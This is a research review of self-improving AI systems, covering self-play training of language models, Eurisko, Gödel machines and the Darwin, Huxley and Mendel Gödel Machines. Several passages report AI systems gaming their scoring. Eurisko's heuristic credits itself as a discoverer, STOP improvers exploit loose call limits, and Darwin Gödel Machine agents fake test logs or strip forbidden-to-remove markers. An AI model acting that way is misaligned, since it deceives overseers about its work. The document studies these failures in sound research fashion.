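Absolute Zero started from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which had already trained on large amounts of text and code. The "zero" means that its further training used no human-written problems or answers, except one example program that returns its input unchanged. Average scores on maths and coding benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion weights (3B), from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7B model, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the 14B model. The 7B model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written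 problems by 1.8 points. On tasks similar to the training problems, the 3B model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving.

### Majority votes instead of a checker

A computer can't check the answers to most questions by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. It trains the proposer and solver as separate copies of a model. In each round, the proposer first trains to write maths questions for which about half of the solver's answers match its most common one. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each ten times. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of its answers match the most common one.

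Suppose six of the ten answers are 12 and four are 15. The question stays in the training set, and the solver earns a reward for answering 12. If the right answer is 15, training makes the mistake more likely. The filter can't easily avoid this, because the solver learns least from the questions it answers most consistently.

Average scores on seven maths benchmarks rose quickly and then fell:

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
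|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The 4B model made 5.5 points of its 6.5-point gain in the first round. Larger models peaked later, but none of these three kept improving. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4B model's score fell to 42.9, almost back to where it started.

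### Wrong answers and badly posed questions

One possible cause is that the model trains on more and more of its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked the 4B model's majority answers against GPT-4o's, and the share judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. With Gemini as the judge, the share fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of the decline, because they found no common level of accuracy at which models began to decline. The 0.6B model peaked in a round when 71% of the answers were right, but the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. However, in the rounds when scores first fell, 53% of the answers were right for the 0.6B model, 52% for the 1.7B and 42% for the 4B. No model declined until nearly half its training answers were wrong, so errors could still be an important cause.

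In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of problem quality from that of reward quality. Their solver predicted the output of programs written in Python or in a very simple language where every program gives one definite whole number. In some training runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for correct answers or for agreement among 16 attempts at the same problem.

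| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the full reward even when it was wrong. In Python, even rewarding correct answers failed without the filter, because the training set filled up with programs whose output could change between runs. The simple language has no such programs, so the solver's accuracy there stayed close to its starting level.

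Filter errors too small to make test accuracy collapse still harmed training. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on similar test problems collapsed only when the filter let through 40% of such programs.

This suggests that R-Zero has a problem besides its wrong answers, since the solver's answers can disagree either because a question is hard or because it makes no sense. Later systems use outside checks in more domains. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks answers with optimisation software, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search environment.

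But a reliable checker doesn't guarantee larger gains in a short run. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the 4B model, Absolute Zero scored 46.4 on the maths benchmarks, below R-Zero's peak of 49.1. Absolute Zero had trained on code, so the subject of the problems may have mattered more than the reliability of the answers.

### Old questions in new words

R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch, but the proposer can still repeat questions from earlier rounds or reuse the same mathematics in a new story. For example, a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about the wheels of motorcycles and cars. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with similar earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%.

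R-Diverse stores the questions from all previous rounds. It translates each new question into a short program that leaves out the story, then penalises the proposer if the program resembles earlier ones. The 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the penalty for resembling earlier rounds.

This is good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline. R-Diverse also trains on majority answers, so wrong answers alone probably don't explain the decline, unless more varied questions also get more accurate answers.

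R-Diverse's gains also slowed. The 4B model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds and 1.9 in the next two. Even in the last round, 53% of new questions repeated old ones. The questions had become only moderately harder. The untrained model could answer 47.5% of those from the first round and 39% of those from the fifth. Pu and colleagues also report a ceiling in their stable runs, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems.

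People can supply some of the missing variety. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) showed the proposer a few human-written examples and mixed others into the solver's training. Its 8B model scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero's.

### Difficult problems that teach nothing

A proposer can also write correct, varied problems that are hard for no useful reason. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). Their 7B model tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In each of about 200 rounds, the model tried each theorem eight times. For every theorem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one for the solver to practise on. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward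 was the theorem's difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". These eventually made up over 80% of its theorems, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these practice theorems than of the full system's, but it proved fewer of the targets.

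The other versions failed in different ways:

- When the proposer did not see the unsolved theorems and had no guide, its problems were no help at all. The solver did no better than one trained only on the targets.
- When the proposer did not learn, the solver soon mastered everything it could write and ran out of useful practice.
- Under a different training method, the solver's attempts at each problem became almost identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer earned no reward and stopped learning.

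The full system eventually proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each target. It kept improving for longer than earlier systems because Lean rejected false proofs, the unsolved theorems gave the proposer something to aim for, and the guide kept the problems sensible. The researchers supplied part of that guidance by reading problems from a long trial run and rewriting the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

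This run still doesn't show unlimited improvement. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once, and it levels off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without. The type of curve they chose always levels off, so the fit is not evidence of whether progress would have continued. The fitted ceiling is 1.6 points higher with the guide, which is not much more than the 1.1 points by which it varied in their checks, although the version with the guide was ahead throughout.

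### New ability or old ability?

The starting model strongly affects how much this training achieves. With R-Zero, the 4B Qwen model gained 6.5 points in maths, while OctoThinker-8B, a larger Llama-derived model, gained only 2.1. With Absolute Zero, an 8B Llama model gained 3.2 points on average, compared with 10.2 for the 7B Qwen model. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained models to use software tools and found that smaller ones levelled off sooner, while its 3B model was still improving after five rounds. *Agent0* gives the solver tools because earlier systems were usually limited by what the model could already do.

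Some researchers therefore suspect that such training mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, using problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts at each.

R-Zero's results fit this account fairly well, since most of the gain came in the first round, after the solver had trained for only 15 steps. The model's ability before training is also hard to measure. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the untrained 4B model scores 37.4 on the *R-Zero* project page and 50.6 in the main results of the final paper. Whatever the cause, this difference is twice the model's gain in maths.

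Bailey and colleagues' theorems are better evidence of new ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone failed to prove 1,346 of them in a run of 4 million attempts. The self-play system made steady progress on those 1,346 from the start and had proved almost 10% of them after 8 million attempts. Its true advantage is probably smaller than this suggests, because it had twice as many attempts and a second ordinary run might have proved some of the 1,346 by luck.

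The distinction between old and new ability is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a proof needs three difficult steps, and a model has a 1% chance of finding each. It will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 80%, the model will find the proof about half the time. The untrained model could have produced the proof in principle, but making a million attempts at every problem is rarely practical. The practice problems are therefore useful stepping stones, even if they only make the model more likely to produce what it could already produce.

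### Why Go was easier

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far self-play can go under better conditions. It began with random weights and used no human games, so its skill cannot have come from human play. Searching ahead before each move let the program find better moves than its neural network would choose alone. It then trained the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner.

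After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

Self-play in Go avoids most of the problems that stop language models from improving on tasks they write themselves. The rules determine the winner, so the program never trains on a wrong result. The program and its opponent are about equally strong, so it gets games of suitable difficulty without having to invent them. Winning is also the whole aim, whereas a practice theorem is useful only if it helps with something else. Self-play can still leave weaknesses that let amateur-level strategies beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

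Lean can check a proof as reliably as the rules of Go determine who won a game, but it provides no way to tell which theorems are worth proving. So Bailey and colleagues had to supply both the 3,323 targets and the instructions for recognising a useful practice problem.

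## Programs that rewrite themselves, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

A system can also rewrite the program around a model without changing the model's weights. If the new program is better at rewriting programs, each round could make the next one easier, so the loop might speed up as well as continue. Researchers tried self-rewriting programs long before language models existed.

### Eurisko's rules about rules

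Eurisko, a program conceived by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in 1976, explored a subject using heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else it studied, so heuristics could modify other heuristics. One general heuristic was to replace a function with one that needed less computation and could often do the same job. When Eurisko studied its own programming language, it turned this heuristic into a more specific rule about using a fast test of equality instead of a slow one.

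Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players at the 1981 national tournament entered fleets of about 20 large ships, but Eurisko won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko fleet won again.

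Eurisko had a lot of help. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded good ones. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Most of the discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

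Eurisko also found loopholes in its own scoring. It gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, and one early heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat eventually noticed that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard written in the same code, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it. He had also let Eurisko edit its own control code, but the edits always caused bugs.

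### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's predecessor, AM, made a strong impression in 1976 by rediscovering concepts in elementary mathematics. But Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat first explained this as a problem of representation.

AM worked by making small changes to definitions written in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets had two short tests, one that the object is a set and one that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short Lisp definitions often produced useful mathematics because Lisp suits mathematics. Heuristics were much longer, and many had a condition or action that took more than a page of code. Small changes to these almost always produced something useless or harmful. In *Why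 AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also held that representation is crucial to what such programs can discover.

Lenat's remedy was to divide each heuristic into many short, labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. A high percentage of changes then produced valuable heuristics. But Eurisko also needed a new kind of part for about every seven heuristics it found, so it had the vocabulary gap that Cao and Yang later described.

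Eurisko did not keep improving, which suggests that representation was not the only problem. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) offered a second explanation. People learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat estimated that Eurisko knew about 10^4 things and a six-year-old child about 10^9. By then he was running Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand, and expected it to start learning mostly on its own around the end of 1994.

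Neither explanation had much experimental support. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed. But if either is right, Eurisko's failure is weak evidence about newer systems. Language models start with far more knowledge than Eurisko had, and the changes they make to code usually make sense.

### A machine that must prove each change

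Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a way to rule out harmful changes altogether. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The second program looks for a rewrite together with a proof that:

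utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

Only then does the machine make the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and will probably spend half of them in one subroutine. A rewrite that takes an hour to install and doubles the subroutine's speed saves about 250 hours. If the machine can prove that extra time is useful, it can justify the rewrite without calculating the exact utility of either option.

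Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal in a particular sense. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. A small gain that blocked a larger one would therefore fail the test, unless taking it immediately was still worth more than waiting. This would protect the machine from deception, provided its axioms are consistent.

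The theorem guarantees that accepted changes are good, but not that the machine will find one. It must ignore any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will become more capable. Schmidhuber points out that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other time-consuming software.

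Nobody knows how to write such proofs for programs built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. Practical systems therefore make a change, test the result and keep it if the score is good enough. This makes self-rewriting feasible, but a change that passes the tests can still do harm that the tests don't detect.

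### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a simple loop of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. An improver takes a solution to a task, a utility function that scores solutions, and a language model, and returns a new solution that should score higher. The researchers wrote the first improver, called the seed improver, which prompts the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score.

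An improver is a program too, so it can work on its own code as long as something can score improvers. The researchers' "meta-utility" does this by averaging the scores of the solutions that improver I produces on a set of tasks D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over each task (u, s) in D

In round t, the current improver receives its own code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score:

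I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Suppose the seed improver produces solutions that score 50, 60 and 70 on three tasks, so its meta-utility is 60. It then prompts the model to rewrite the improver's own code and gets three versions, with meta-utilities of 58, 61 and 66. It returns the highest-scoring version, which becomes the improver for the next round.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label marks whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, but some labels are wrong, and a solution must predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh puzzles across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The average fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

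Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing random pieces of text in a small share of lines, were safe for a short solution but harmful to the improver itself. Whether the loop improved or deteriorated therefore depended on the language model, which the loop could not change.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 experiments, after four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks without further optimisation:

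| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gain was largest on 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. These results are good evidence that the improver had become better at improving programs in general, but they don't show that it had become better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver can gain one ability without the other.

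The improvers that GPT-4 proposed mostly used standard search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and builds on each of them. Others were genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Some of the resulting scaffolds resembled ones that researchers published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. GPT-4 had therefore probably not copied the published ones, although the search methods they used were decades old.

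As with Eurisko, the loop exploited flaws in its scoring. One improver produced a program that returned predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on calls to the language model, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

### Keeping an archive of agents

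The Self-Taught Optimizer kept only one improver at a time and measured skill at self-improvement only indirectly, through other tasks. Two later systems each used a single agent that both solved tasks and edited its own code. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Gödel Agent's (2024) tasks did not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) reduced this mismatch by practising on coding problems, since editing its own code is also a coding problem. This agent always built on its best version so far.

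The Darwin Gödel Machine also improves coding agents, but it can branch from any working version in its archive. It starts with one deliberately simple agent, which consists of a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each new agent comes from five steps:

1. *Parent selection.* The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
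2. *Diagnosis.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. *Self-edit.* The parent gets its own code and the proposal, and writes the change.
4. *Staged tests.* The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code and does well enough, it gets 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, an agent that scores over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
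5. *Storage.* The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

For an agent with score α and n working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

If the archive held only three agents, the chances might be:

| Score | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
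| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

The weaker agent in the second row is slightly more likely to be the next parent than the best one, because the system has not yet tried to build on the weaker one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real reported problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. The SWE-bench score was about the same as that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but lower than those of the best closed-source agents. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

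These scores are now of historical interest. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 80% on both benchmarks, with a second attempt allowed on Polyglot, and today's leading models have largely solved them. The experiment still matters because Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which were necessary.

### What the archive and the self-edits added

The first of three reduced versions kept only the latest working agent and had no archive. The second kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does. In the third, the original simple agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing.

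| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the latest agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without an archive, the agents hardly improved, because a bad edit damaged the only agent available to make the next edit. Most of the archive's benefit seems to come from being able to return to a good version. On SWE-bench, always returning to the best agent scored 16.7 points more than keeping only the latest. Allowing weaker agents as parents too added another 10.3 points.

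This second gain is the one that supports the stepping-stone argument. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent also fits the argument, since two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

The third comparison suggests that self-editing also helped. In the full system, about 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with about 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent made every edit.

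The differences in the table are less certain than they look. On 50 tasks, scores of 38%, 30% and 28% mean 19, 15 and 14 solved tasks, so a few lucky answers could change the order. Choosing the highest-scoring agent from an archive also favors lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. An agent with a true success rate of 30.7% would solve at least 19 of 50 tasks about one time in six, and the search tested many agents.

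Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot experiment three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the main result there was not a fluke. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run. The comparison between the full system and its reduced versions matched the number of iterations but not the budget. On SWE-bench, the full system cost more than twice as much as the version without an archive or the version without self-editing, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. That is reasonable, but spending another $12,000 on the reduced versions would have tested whether they had stagnated.

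### Inventions that people already had

The main changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents were:

- viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file
- editing a file by replacing a particular piece of text instead of rewriting everything
- checking a proposed fix before submitting it
- making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best
- keeping a record of earlier attempts and why they failed

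People had already thought of all these changes in some form. SWE-agent, a coding agent that researchers built by hand in 2024, could view and edit selected lines. Reflexion, from 2023, kept notes on failed attempts to guide later ones. The starting agent also had a hint, because the description of its editing tool stated that the tool did not support partial viewing or partial edits. The first two changes therefore added ordinary features that the designers had left out to keep the starting agent simple.

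The language model had probably read about many of these techniques during training. The system still had to write working versions of them and find out which ones helped, so the result has some value. But it is evidence of catching up with human designers, which is easier than continuing to improve once there are no known ideas left to rediscover.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the changes helped when the agent ran on a different language model. During the search, agents had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and o3-mini for Polyglot.

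| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

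The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its changes raised the score even more than they had with the original model. The Polyglot agent's changes added little more than one point with either new model. Zhang and colleagues interpret both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot changes seem mostly to have fixed problems specific to o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score to 32.0%, which was higher than the score reached after 80 iterations of self-editing.

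Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change

The agents' programming language, Python, can in principle express any program, but people fixed much of the system from outside:

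- the language models' weights
- the benchmarks and the procedure for scoring agents on them
- the rules for storing agents and choosing parents
- the separate model that diagnosed failures, and its instructions

Later systems such as Hyperagents and the Huxley-Gödel Machine changed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's design. In the original, a separate model, o1, diagnosed the parent agent's failures and suggested an improvement. People had instructed o1 to propose general tools rather than fixes for particular projects, and its prompt included the hidden tests that the parent had failed. The agent then rewrote its own code to carry out o1's suggestion. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do its own diagnosis, but they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

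Keeping the evaluator fixed was sensible, because agents can cheat when they are able to interfere with it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that wrote fake logs showing passes on tests they had never run. The researchers then used the system to try to reduce this behaviour, with a score based on special markers that recorded real tool use. Some new versions solved the problem, but another got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions prohibited. People caught this because the archive recorded every change, but a system that made thousands of changes a day would be much harder to check by hand.

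Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed language model limits what their system can achieve. They suggest letting later versions rewrite the code that trains the model, and changing the tasks as the agents improve. They leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

The SWE-bench run had not clearly levelled off. Its best agent descends from the low-scoring version at iteration 56, so the final gain came in the last third of the run. But 80 iterations are too few to tell steady progress from the start of a plateau, and there was only one run. A much longer run would need harder tasks, because no agent can score above 100% on a fixed benchmark.

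## Tests of whether self-improving agents get better at improving

A coding agent that doubles its benchmark score by rewriting itself has become better at coding, but its improvements will compound only if it has also become better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding scores as a proxy for this second skill, because an agent edits itself by writing code. Newer systems test whether the proxy is accurate or try to avoid relying on it.

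### Good agents with poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, used finished family trees of agents to test how well the score-based measures that earlier systems used to choose parents predicted the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlations were weak: 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, and 0.44 and 0.27 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' best scores.

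They proposed judging an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure, clade-metaproductivity, is:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in the clade of a when the search ends

Here U is an agent's success rate, and E averages over the ways the search might go. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

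estimate(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose an original agent R has offspring P and Q, which have two offspring each, and every agent has taken ten tests:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Tests passed in its clade | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 2 of 10 | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| P | R | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| P1 | P | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
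| P2 | P | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Q | R | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Q1 | Q | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Q2 | Q | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

P did better than Q on its own tests, but P's offspring got worse and Q's got better, so Q has the higher estimate. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is its own score. The system chooses parents partly at random but favours high estimates, so Q2 is the most likely parent.

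The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents.

The clade estimate predicted descendants' scores better than the two alternatives, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot after the researchers removed results that would have revealed the answer. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. When all agents were weighted equally, the advantage on SWE-bench shrank, with a correlation of 0.51 for the clade estimate compared with 0.44 and 0.41 for the alternatives.

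The effect on the final agents was smaller. With 800 tests each on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved the starting agent from 40.0% to 53.3%, and the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine improved the same agent to 56.7%, solving two more tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much processor time, partly because it could run tests and edits in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On related tasks that the search had never used, its agent scored 40.1%, about the same as the 39.6% scored by a leading human-built agent with the same language model.

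Wang and colleagues proved that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under assumptions that include proofs using no resources. But an agent's CMP may be high because the agent is good at editing code or because it gave its descendants good code to start from. CMP doesn't separate the two, so it is useful for guiding search but cannot show that agents are getting better at improving.

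### Better evidence for each edit

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent sees the log of one failed task before it rewrites itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept that system's way of choosing parents and added two kinds of edit that use more evidence:

- *Clonal mutation*, the existing kind, uses one failure by one agent.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares one agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed.
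- *Cross-lineage hybridisation* compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the family tree. The failing agent can learn from the other's approach without copying its code.

Comparing failures can narrow down their cause. Suppose one failed task required searching files, editing code and running tests, and another required running tests and remembering earlier attempts. Either failure alone would leave two or three possible causes, but if the same defect caused both, it must be in how the agent runs tests.

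The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine were compared using the same starting agents, 200 tests, 24 edits and a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On a Polyglot sample, the Huxley system raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel system raised it to 93.2%. On a SWE-bench sample, the Huxley system raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel system raised it to 78.3%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the agent that the Mendel system had evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7%, up from its ancestor's 16.7%, while the Huxley system's agent fell to 13.3%.

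The Polyglot score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridisation. The Huxley system scored 77.9%, above the version without hybridisation, even though it has neither kind of comparison, so differences of a few points may well be chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs. The 15-point gap on Polyglot is less likely to be chance.

These results suggest that a better improver achieves more with the same budget, which is necessary for improvements to compound. But people designed the change that made this improver better, and the loop could only choose among their three kinds of edit.

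### An improver that can rewrite itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the improver part of the code it can edit. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that makes the changes. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and it can change anything in the program, including its own instructions. The system keeps an archive of hyperagents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

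The researchers ran the system with an editable improver for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On new papers, median accuracy over five runs reached 0.71. When the original meta agent had to make every edit, the median was 0. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks reached 0.59, which was not significantly lower. The editable improver therefore at least roughly replaced the human work of adapting the system.

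Some meta agents had built themselves a record of scores across rounds and a memory for lessons. One stored note, for example, observed that the latest version accepted 94% of papers because an earlier change had over-corrected, and a later note set out stricter criteria for rejection. Since such tools could help with many jobs, Zhang and colleagues tested the improvers on a new one, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their measure was improvement@k:

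imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent produces up to k new task agents, and the researchers pick the best one using separate validation problems. They keep the meta agent frozen throughout to measure the skill it already has. If the starting agent scores 0.2 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.5, imp@50 is the difference, 0.3.

They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagents separately:

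| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 on olympiad grading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent and meta agent | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0–0.560 |
| Neither | 0 | 0–0.130 |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is the best evidence from these systems that a loop can produce an agent that is better at making improvements, and that this skill transfers to a different kind of task.

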